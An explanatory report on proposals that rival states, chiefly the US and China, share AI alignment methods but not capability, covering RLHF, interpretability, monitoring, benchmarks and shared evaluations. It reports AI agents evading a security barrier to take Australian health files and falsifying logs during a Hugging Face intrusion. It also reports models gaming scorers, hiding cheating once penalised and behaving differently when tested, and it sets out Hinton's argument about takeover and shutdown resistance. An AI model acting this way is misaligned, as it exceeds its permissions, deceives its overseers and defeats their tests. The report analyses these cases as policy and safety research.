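# Sharing AI alignment work between rival nations

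## The proposal to share alignment work but not AI technology

Some researchers propose that states competing to build the most powerful artificial intelligence should still help one another keep it under human control. They mainly mean the United States and China, which have the most influence over how AI develops. The best-known version of the proposal comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI and won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. In Shanghai in July 2025, he suggested that each country do its own research into making AI benevolent and share the results with all the others, though it could keep secret whatever makes its AI more intelligent.

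### Alignment and capability

Suppose a company trains an AI model to repair software, and a customer asks it to fix a program that keeps failing its tests. The model's capability is what it can do, whatever its goals. In this case, that means being able to find the fault and write a working repair. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that its makers or users intend, and not seek control of its own. A capable but badly aligned model might delete the tests because that is the quickest way to stop them failing, even though it could repair the program as the customer wanted.

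This model is a frontier model if it is one of the most capable in existence at the time. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it, for instance by training away its good behaviour.

If the company discovered a training method that stopped the model from deleting tests, then under methods-sharing the company or its government would send that method to a rival country, whose laboratories would apply it to their own models. The company's country would keep the weights and the recipe that made the model good at programming. A shared AI would be a far larger undertaking, because several nations would build, own or govern one model together and would have to agree on who holds the weights and whose instructions the model follows. Hinton proposes methods-sharing, which leaves every country with its own AI and its own secrets.

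### Hinton's argument

Hinton begins with AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little human guidance. An agent has to set its own subgoals. In an interview of 9 July 2025, included in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he compared this to travelling from Switzerland to North America, which first requires getting to an airport. Gaining power helps with almost any task, and an agent cannot finish a task if it is switched off, so a capable agent may come to seek power and resist shutdown even if nobody gave it a hostile aim. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes Hinton's warning that, even with no malicious person involved, an AI could arrive at subgoals that make it "want to get rid of people".

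Hinton does not expect an off switch to help. Jin and Qian (2025) report in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* that he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 that a system much cleverer than its operators would talk them out of using the switch, as easily as an adult manipulates a three-year-old. He likened humanity to someone raising a tiger cub as a pet, who can either train it not to attack or get rid of it. Hinton sees no way of getting rid of AI, so training is the only option left.

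Hinton expects no cooperation on cyberattacks, autonomous weapons or disinformation, because governments use them against one another and a country that shared a good defence would make its own attacks less effective. But every government would lose from an AI takeover. "People cooperate when interests are aligned," he told Jin and Qian, adding that a country that found a good way to prevent a takeover would be very happy to share it.

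The proposal depends on one technical claim. According to China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025), Hinton said that the techniques for training a benevolent AI "may be moderately independent of the techniques required to make AI smarter". If they are, a country can share the first and withhold the second. Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025) summarizes the proposal. Nations may be reluctant to share what makes AI more intelligent or competitive, but they should be willing to share what makes it safer, and a network of AI safety research institutes would develop and pass on the methods.

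The whole arrangement depends on Hinton's technical claim, which he hedges with "may be" and "moderately". If alignment work is only moderately independent of AI technology, some of what a country shares will also help the recipient build a stronger AI, and the question is then how much it will help.

The claim about interests is stronger, but it depends on governments believing in the danger. Hinton's own estimates are rough. In the July 2025 interview he accepted a figure of about 20 percent for a catastrophe within 20 years, and called such numbers "gut feelings". A government that puts the risk at one percent, or that trusts its own laboratories to manage it, has much less reason to give anything away. Agreement at a conference doesn't prove much either. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an essay from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong (2025) describes scientists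 and policymakers from China, the United States and Europe nodding gravely at Hinton's Shanghai speech. Dong notes that experts have identified shared risks at conference after conference, but finds a "profound paradox" behind the apparent consensus.

### What Hinton added in 2026

Hinton still makes the argument about interests. In 央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme that the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV released on 5 October, he compared the present with the 1950s. He said the United States and the Soviet Union opposed each other on many things but could still cooperate to prevent a global nuclear war because neither wanted one. Likewise, he said, no country wants AI to take over.

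He has also become more specific about what a benevolent AI would be like. Within weeks of the Shanghai speech, *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"* (Zhang, 2025) reported his suggestion that developers build a kind of maternal care into AI instead of trying to enforce obedience. He repeated it in Toronto in spring 2026, arguing that a baby and its mother are a model of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* quotes him calling the idea "the best I can do here, so far". By October he was questioning whether a protective drive would last in systems able to change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, which relayed a report from the Spanish news agency EFE.

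The Shanghai version of the proposal is easiest to picture if one country finds a working alignment technique and the others want it. Hinton says nobody has one yet, so for now rivals could exchange only research in progress, such as partial methods and reports of what failed. This material is harder to value than a finished technique, and a government would probably feel less pressure to offer it.

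Hinton's other demands in 2026 go well beyond sharing. BetaKit reports that he has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. In September, according to Mint's *AI could target humans to reduce carbon dioxide*, he asked governments to set up independent assessment of highly advanced systems before release, modelled on the US drug regulator. In October he joined 400 scientists who want a global body for AI containment, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Unlike sharing methods, a ban would require developers to slow down. But Hinton never presented sharing as sufficient. In the July 2025 interview he called US-Chinese collaboration on the takeover problem the "thin end of a wedge" and said it would make matters "a bit less bad".

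### A Chinese counterpart

Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state research institute in Beijing, made a similar distinction in September 2026, writing that the two countries need not share model parameters (the weights) or core technologies. Liu defines the boundary by what the countries can withhold rather than, as Hinton does, by what they should share.

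On the Chinese side, Liu's colleague Li Yan (李豔) proposes a more cautious programme than Hinton's. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, Li suggests that China and the United States notify each other of major AI incidents, work through scenarios of extreme risk together and share their experience in governance. China could explain how it regulates algorithms, synthetic media and agents, and the United States could explain how it deploys frontier models securely and how its government and companies share information. Li's list includes no training methods and would expose less than Hinton's.

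Li's reasoning does support Hinton's premise about interests. Li writes that all of humanity would suffer from a serious accident, and that a single country has almost no room for trial and error. Others in China have gone further. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, collects Chinese statements on AI risk, including a warning that AI may in the long term replace humankind and cause its extinction. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence and went looking for encouraging signs, so its collection shows that such views exist in China but is poor evidence of how widely officials hold them.

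### The rivalry

Computing power is the scarcest input to frontier AI, and the United States has far more of it than China. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States has roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union about 5 percent. These are round figures from an opinion article, so they are reliable only as orders of magnitude.

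The two countries' models are much closer than their hardware. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in July 2026 on an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. By mid-September newer models had pushed it down to ninth. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who calls the gap "narrow and fragile". The same article reports that on 8 September three US agencies, including the FBI and the NSA, accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced US models by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

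A narrow gap in AI capability makes sharing alignment methods both more useful and riskier. Each side has laboratories good enough to use a rival's alignment methods, but each also has reason to fear that a small leak of capability would change which country leads. Both governments are guarding their technology more closely: Washington restricts exports of advanced chips, and in July Beijing was weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs, as Levi Li (2026) reports in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*.

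### The common danger

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made the danger less hypothetical. In July, during a safety exercise, AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the exercise's scorer worked.

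The other incident crossed a border. According to CCTV News (央视新闻), an OpenAI agent was collecting Australian medical data in June when a security barrier stopped it. The agent got around the barrier, entered a data portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI publicly apologised on 28 September.

In the Australian case, and in the other on METR's reading, agents crossed a boundary while pursuing something connected with their task. This is Hinton's subgoal problem on a small scale, and neither case was an attempt at takeover. The cases are evidence that developers cannot yet keep capable agents within their limits, but much weaker evidence that more capable agents would try to seize control.

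The Australian case is more instructive for rival states. Australia is a US ally, but if the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's server instead, officials in Beijing would have had to judge quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that such intrusions would likely trigger the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September.

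The Hugging Face case also includes an example of help between rivals. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, points out that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the agents. Z.ai had already released this capable model to everyone, so no one had to decide whether to trust a rival with a secret.

### What the proposal needs

Hinton's argument is short, and it passes quickly over several things that have to be true before a government could act on it.

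1. Alignment methods have to come apart from capability, at least far enough that a country can send the one without giving away much of the other. Where they do not, rivals may still have other safety work to exchange, such as tests, standards and tools for verification, which means checking that a claim about a model, a training run or a data centre is true.
2. Each state has to gain more from a safer rival than it loses by helping a competitor.
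3. The recipient has to be able to trust that a method works and contains no backdoor, a hidden flaw that the sender planted for later use. The sender, for its part, will want to know that the rival actually applies the method.
4. The law has to permit the transfer, and so do the companies that own much of the relevant knowledge.
5. Hostile governments have to be capable of keeping up such an exchange for years. The nearest evidence is what nuclear powers did with safety technology, and how joint science between rival states has fared.

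A shared AI would need most of this, plus an agreement on who owns and controls the system and what values it should follow. Either version also needs governments that want it. The US-China dialogue on AI is an early measure of whether those two governments do, and they have set its next round for November 2026.

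## Whether alignment methods can be separated from capability

Hinton's technical claim is about alignment methods in general, but a government would have to decide whether to share each one. It would want to know what the rival would receive, which might be an idea, code, data or a trained model. It would also want to know the method's capability spillover, meaning the gain in capability that safety research brings as a side effect. A method that makes a model no more capable can still help a rival by making the model much easier to sell, because sales fund the next model.

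### How preference training did both jobs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, has been in commercial use longer than any other alignment method. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped invent RLHF.

A language model starts out by learning to predict the next word in a huge body of text. It picks up a great deal of knowledge that way but is not much use to a customer, since it may well continue a question with three more questions. OpenAI dealt with this in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps:

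1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained its existing model, GPT-3, to imitate them.
2. The model produced several answers to the same request, and contractors ranked them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The training assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean even odds and a wide gap means near certainty.
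3. The language model answered new requests, the reward model scored the answers, and OpenAI adjusted the language model's weights to raise the scores. It subtracted a penalty when the model drifted too far from the version of step 1, because otherwise a model tends to find strange answers that score well and that no person would want.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2022) reported that OpenAI's contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT about 85 percent of the time. InstructGPT was also safer in some respects. On tasks where it had to stick to a given text, it made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The extra training took less than 2 percent of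 the computation used to train GPT-3.

RLHF made the abilities a model already had available to anyone who could type a request. It did not obviously make the model cleverer. Early versions did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training. Hinton told journalists that RLHF enabled the public release of today's chatbots and gave OpenAI a huge advantage over Google, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) also uses RLHF as its example of a safety technique that improves performance.

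Under methods-sharing, a country that sent RLHF to a rival in 2021 would have sent a central part of a mass-market product. Sending it now would give away very little, because the idea is public and every serious laboratory uses it. The risk for a sender is greatest with a new method whose commercial value nobody has noticed yet. The preference data used in RLHF are now worth more than the method. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites roughly 300,000 pairs of ranked answers for one openly documented model, Tülu 3, and over 1.4 million human comparisons for Meta's Llama 2-Chat.

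### Four other methods

Training on written principles replaces many of the human raters. The developer writes a list of rules, sometimes called a constitution, and the model criticises and rewrites its own answers against the list. A model also judges which of two answers follows the rules better, and those judgements replace the contractors' rankings. A rival would receive the list, the code that applies it and perhaps the resulting data. The rival would learn little from the list and could substitute its own rules. The procedure is more valuable, because machine feedback costs far less than human feedback and a laboratory can also use it to train models for purposes other than good conduct.

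Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, have found that refusing a harmful request depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal activity. This direction is a pattern of numbers that strengthens when the model is about to refuse. Chen and colleagues set AI agents to find defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, and the agents combined ordinary safety training with edits to this pattern. A recipient of this work would get the idea and the code but would have to locate the pattern in its own model. It could also use the same code to delete the pattern and produce a model that refuses almost nothing.

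Monitoring is possible because many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can read it for signs of misconduct. Chen and colleagues monitored their own agents this way across 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and one agent called this "just a lottery" in its reasoning. A recipient would get the monitor's instructions and code, and ideally a collection of known cases of misconduct to test it on. Monitoring doesn't change the model, so it adds no capability, but a company that can catch misbehaving agents can use agents in more places. Monitoring also works only if the reasoning reveals the misconduct, and Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

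In adversarial testing, people or programs attack a model to make it misbehave, and the developer trains the model on the attacks that succeed. A country receiving this work would get attack prompts, the code that generates them and records of what worked. This material would do little to make the recipient's models more capable, but it may help the recipient attack the sender's products, because attacks devised against one model often work on others.

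| Method | What the recipient gets | How far it makes a model safer | How far it makes a model more capable or saleable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | An idea and code; ranked answers and a reward model if the sender is generous | Fewer invented facts, better obedience; can also teach flattery | Little raw ability, but very large commercial value when it was new |
| Training on written principles | A list of rules, code, sometimes generated data | Much like preference training, with the rules open to inspection | Makes feedback cheaper, including for other kinds of training |
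| Interpretability | Ideas and tools; measurements that fit only one model | Mostly diagnosis so far, with some use against jailbreaks | Probably small so far |
| Monitoring a model's reasoning | Instructions, code, examples of misconduct | Catches some misconduct but does not correct the model | No added ability; makes agents easier to deploy |
| Adversarial testing | Attack prompts, code, records of results | Finds flaws, and training can then repair the known ones | Very little |

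Only preference training has a commercial history long enough to judge by. The other entries in the last column are estimates.

### Whether safety scores only track capability

If more capable models were automatically safer, countries would have little alignment work to share, because each would get safety from its own capability research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how closely models' scores on safety benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to measure safety, correlate with their general capability.

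They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, ranging from school mathematics to medical questions, and put them on a common scale. They then calculated the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between the models, so it can serve as a single capability score. Next, they ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Every safety test is scored so that higher means safer.

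| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI (QuALITY) | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that suit human preferences (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Winning users' votes against other models (Chatbot Arena) | 0.62 |
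| Resisting jailbreaks (three kinds of attack) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not seeking power in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.46 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge that would help build weapons or attack computers (WMDP) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety test that correlates with them this strongly is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Around half of the safety tests did so. Ren and colleagues call passing off a gain in capability as a gain in safety "safetywashing".

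The results divide roughly into those about a model's knowledge and those about its behavior. More capable models have more knowledge of ethics but also flatter their users more. Ren and colleagues suggest this division and add that nobody should rely on it without measuring.

The negative correlations support Hinton's premise. Capability research alone will not produce those kinds of safety, so rivals have a reason to want the methods that do, and research on those methods is not simply capability research under another name. Where the correlations are high, however, two governments that agreed to exchange "alignment research" could end up exchanging ways to make models answer questions better. Ren and colleagues find that many methods in scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI that outperforms its supervisors, are repackaged capability research.

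Later studies have mostly confirmed that capability does not by itself produce good behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models acting as agents use dangerous capabilities, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on LMArena. Ren and colleagues had counted LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, as an alignment test, while *PropensityBench* uses it to measure capability, so researchers evidently use the words "alignment" and "capability" loosely.

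*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on two knowledge tests with their behavior as agents. Models with higher knowledge scores tended to do better at simulated retail tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. They also tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional office scenarios, but that correlation weakened from −0.44 across 21 models to −0.16 when the researchers enlarged the group to 40. Models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety from one developer to another. This fits the idea that a developer's methods matter, though the researchers claim no causal effect and call their whole analysis exploratory.

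*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, gives more reason to distrust the tests. It covered 53 models and 56 benchmarks. On tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, models' rankings correlated more strongly with their capability rankings than with one another, although the correlation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. In one question from a widely used bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may get it wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning. Desai and colleagues also found that tests scored by an AI judge resembled each other more than tests meant to measure the same thing did. Some of the correlations in this literature may therefore come from how researchers score the tests.

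All these studies compare different models, but a government would want to know what one method does to one model. The experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer. Their AI agents looked for ways to train away ten faults, including deception, flattery and power-seeking, in open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. A method failed if the model then scored clearly lower in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. For every fault, the leading method that passed also reduced the fault on a test the agents had not seen.

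So developers can improve behaviour in small models without much loss of capability. A country worried about helping a rival, however, needs to know whether capability went up, and this check covers only losses. A large gain seems unlikely from half an hour of training on one chip, mostly on material the model had generated itself, but the experiment doesn't rule it out. "Moderately independent" seems a fair description of the evidence so far. But that evidence comes from faults that researchers already know how to measure, and Hinton is worried about systems much cleverer than the models tested.

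### When a method depends on secrets

An alignment method can have no spillover into capability and still be impossible to share usefully. The software-repair model that deletes tests probably learned to do so because its training rewarded it whenever the tests stopped failing, and the fix might be to change that reward. To apply the fix, a rival would have to know how the original reward worked, what tasks the model practised on and at what stage of training the sender changed the reward. But these details would reveal how the sender made the model good at programming, which it meant to keep secret.

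The best methods the agents found also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had practised on. About three-quarters of all the agents' methods used training material made from the model's own answers, so a recipient could follow the written procedure with its own model and need nothing else from the sender.

A second experiment in the same paper is closer to the situation of a frontier laboratory. Chen and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 write training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, the corrected version scored 65 percent on an alignment test, against 72 percent for the model Anthropic released after full alignment training. It needed only about 2,400 examples, which came from simple templates and public datasets.

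A laboratory could easily send a rival 2,400 examples. But Anthropic had already given that early version some alignment training, and the same examples might do much less for a rival's model with a different history. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether their improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which frontier laboratories do a lot of and reveal little about. A sender who wanted to adapt a method to the rival's model would also have to ask the rival for its secrets.

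### When AI does the research

The same experiments suggest that the ability to produce alignment methods is becoming a competitive technology. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, wrote it up, trained the model and sent it to a separate program for scoring. They then read one another's results and tried again.

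Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method. For all seven faults that the people worked on, the agents found a method better than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and each person received $150 an hour. The comparison favored the agents because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck contributed to it. Chen and colleagues therefore present the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. In a separate comparison, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

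If this holds up, the country with the best models and the most chips will also produce the most alignment methods. It could still share those methods easily, because the agents had to describe each one in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Sharing the agents would be much riskier. The procedure improves a model's score on whatever tests its operator chooses, so a rival could use it for capability research by replacing the deception tests with programming tests. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to obtain. A rival with access to the underlying model could also try to distil it, and US agencies already accuse Chinese developers of distillation.

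A rival that received only finished methods would depend on the leader for the next one. That dependence might not last long, because Sonnet 5 could help to align a model somewhat stronger than itself. A country whose models are slightly behind could probably use them to do the same on its own, if it had the computing power.

There is also doubt about how far automated research can go. Chen and colleagues chose faults for which good tests exist, but much of alignment research has no such tests. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated work there could look convincing and contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. The developer would then be wrongly confident that it had aligned a model, and if it shared the work, a rival could make the same mistake.

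### Whether there is a reliable method to share

In his Hinton Lectures in November 2026, Christiano called the risk of an AI takeover within three years high and the available fixes "promising but partial" (Christiano and Wiblin). He was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit working on a theoretical fallback in case present methods fail. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

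Rob Wiblin, who introduces the published lectures, explains that current training produces models that increasingly cheat to get high scores, and that when developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He says none of the fixes on offer "can yet be counted on to work".

Christiano also doubts particular methods. BetaKit quotes him saying that RLHF, which he helped invent, "will probably break down at some point". Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, a Romanian account of a Business Insider story, reports his view that nobody has yet shown that monitoring a model's reasoning works or that weaker models can supervise stronger ones. He is no more optimistic about his own alternative, and puts the Alignment Research Center's chance of success closer to 10 percent than to 50.

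Christiano admits that his estimate of takeover risk is a subjective opinion not based on a quantitative model, and a government could reasonably discount it. His account of the methods is harder to dismiss, because he helped to develop the most successful of them. A result from Chen and colleagues also supports his account. On their alignment test, which simulates situations meant to provoke misconduct, Claude Opus 4.8 fell 28 points short of a perfect score even after Anthropic's full alignment training. Anthropic could draw on every published alignment method and its own unpublished work, and it had a strong commercial reason to do better.

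Until someone finds a reliable alignment method, rivals can exchange only partial methods and records of failure, but these can still be useful. For example, if penalising cheating teaches some models to hide it, a laboratory that learns this from a rival can avoid releasing a model that only appears to have stopped cheating. Nothing in that warning would help the laboratory make a model more capable.

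Chen and colleagues tested something similar on a very small scale. They ran their search for a way to reduce flattery with and without a forum where the five agents posted results, including failed attempts. The agents closed 23.3 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score with the forum, and 17.1 percent without it. Each figure comes from a single run, and the agents were in effect colleagues, with no reason to withhold results.

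Rival states have reasons to withhold some alignment work. From a detailed report of a failure, a recipient can learn how to make the sender's model fail again, and may learn how the sender trained it. A partial method can also do harm if the recipient mistakes it for a complete one and releases a model sooner as a result. For that reason, a record of where a method broke down may be more useful to the recipient than the method itself. The sender could often describe the breakdown in general terms, without the prompts that caused it or the details of training.

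## Which other safety work rivals could share: tests, standards, tools and verification

Rivals could also share safety work that does not itself change how a model behaves, such as tests, rules for reporting accidents and ways of checking each other's claims. In April 2025 Bucknall and colleagues, 22 researchers mostly at British and North American institutions, compared how risky it would be to work with a rival on each of four such areas.

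They distinguish two forms of cooperation. In coordination, countries agree on a goal and each pursues it separately. Ministers from 27 nations and the European Union did this in the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, which set out shared intentions for AI but no joint work. In collaboration, the parties work together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they tested models. Collaboration usually exposes more, because a partner may need access to the other side's staff, computers or models. Under methods-sharing, each country would do its own research, as in coordination, but would also hand over the results.

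### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues assess each area against four risks:

1. The work could advance the global frontier by making the most capable models more capable, or by making them fit for uses that were too unreliable before.
2. It could help the rival more than oneself. This worries a country in the lead most, since the follower may learn more from the results or from the equipment and knowledge it receives for the project.
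3. It could expose sensitive information about something other than AI. Researchers who want to estimate how much damage AI cyberattacks could do to a country's networks need to know where those networks are weak.
4. It could give a partner an opening for harm, for instance by letting it plant a backdoor in shared software.

Capability spillover can cause either of the first two. Even if both countries gain equally, they may make AI more powerful everywhere, and a government worried about a takeover would also count that as a loss.

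### How the four areas compare

A verification device in a data centre might check a country's declaration of how much computing power it used to train a model. This would not teach anyone to train a better model, because both sides know in advance which fact they are checking. But an inspector who counts the chips may also see the building's security systems, and a partner that helped design the device could add a backdoor to hide its own violations. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

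Protocols are written statements of good practice. Two countries could agree on what a secure store for model weights has to withstand while keeping their own security measures secret. Bucknall and colleagues consider protocols the safest area for cooperation because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. The danger is more political, since countries use standards to promote their own interests. Bucknall and colleagues cite China, which has made foreign firms follow telecommunications standards that favour Chinese companies, though they call such misuse the exception. The United States has similar ambitions. In May 2026, while the two governments were discussing a protocol on best practices for AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his government would put in "US best practices, US values" and "roll those out to the world", according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing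 AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Beijing could reject a standard because it promotes US interests, even if sharing it gave away no technology.

Infrastructure means the tools and machines that safety researchers use. It includes Inspect, free software from the UK's AI safety institute for running tests on models. It could also include a jointly owned cluster of AI chips. A cluster would allow safety experiments on very large models, but a partner could also use it to train a more dangerous model. The other owners would have a fair chance of noticing because they would be using the same machines.

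Evaluations, or structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, carry the less obvious risk of revealing ways to improve a model's performance. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers have to draw out its best performance, and the techniques for doing so are useful to any developer. Researchers found, for instance, that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A rival that helps design a demanding test may learn new techniques of this kind. Rivals would need to share fewer secrets to test for bias or false statements.

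| Area | Advances the global frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

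No rating is higher than moderate, perhaps because Bucknall and colleagues chose areas where cooperation had already begun or had prominent supporters, which probably left out the riskiest kinds of work. The ratings also average over very different projects. Sharing free test software is probably safer than designing a chip-checking device with a rival, even though infrastructure as a whole is rated riskier than verification.

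### A common test for biological weapons

Two rival states would both have reason to find out whether a new model would give an amateur serious help in making a biological weapon. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists, companies and officials that Singapore hosted in May, reports that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of this kind.

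The test needs difficult questions with correct answers, perhaps about the laboratory problems that amateurs usually fail to solve. The states cannot exchange these, because a list of the hardest steps with their solutions would be part of a weapons manual and would show a rival what the other state's experts know. Anyone trying to build a dangerous model could use the questions to measure progress. If the questions leaked into training data, a model could answer from memory, and the test would no longer measure its ability.

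The states can share almost everything around the questions. They could agree on how many there are, whether the model may search the internet, how examiners mark a partly correct answer, and what score obliges a government to alert the other. The Singapore document also lists what an evaluation report should record:

- the version of the system
- the environment in which it ran
- the task
- the way testers drew out its abilities
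- what counted as success
- the assumptions that connect the result to a real danger

Two rivals could use this as a common form, provided they described the task and the testers' techniques only in general terms.

Each state would then write its own secret questions, and one set might be easier than the other. The states could correct for this by comparing each model's score with that of human experts. Say the first state's biologists average 40 percent on its questions and a model scores 50, while the second state's biologists average 60 percent and a model scores 75. Both models score 1.25 times the expert average. If the agreed threshold were 1.2, both governments would send an alert, although the raw scores are far apart. The method works only if the two groups of biologists are about equally good. As a check, both states could run their tests on the same publicly available model and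 compare only whether it crossed the threshold. If the results differed, the states would know that their tests were not equivalent, without seeing each other's questions.

Each government would still have to believe the other's results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines three policy goals, one of which is confirming that evaluations are authentic. Bucknall and colleagues mention early prototypes of secure test environments that keep the questions private.

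Using the same format for every test also has a drawback that was less apparent in early 2025. Some models now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. The Singapore document reports that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Claude 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that the tests could not give reliable evidence of its alignment. A model that had learned the two states' standard format might hide what it knew about biology. The states would do better to standardise the scoring and the threshold but keep varying how the questions look.

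The document also recommends shared filters that remove weapons-related material from training data. A filter makes a model less capable in one dangerous field, so it carries little risk of spillover. But a rival could learn what the sender considers dangerous from the filter's code or word list, so the two states might have to share only a general description. The document also prioritizes screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA, which reveals nothing about anyone's AI.

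### Reporting incidents

Bucknall and colleagues rate protocols for reporting AI incidents among the easier things to share. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news stories, so they miss whatever companies keep to themselves. A common standard would specify what counts as an incident, how serious one must be to require a report, what the report contains and who receives it.

Defining an incident is difficult, and specialists gave VOA different answers about what the planned US-Chinese incident channel should cover. Paul Triolo expected it to cover intrusions like the Australian one in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, which would probably exclude such intrusions. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected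 behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. In the first hours after an incident, even the government sending the alert might not know which of these it was.

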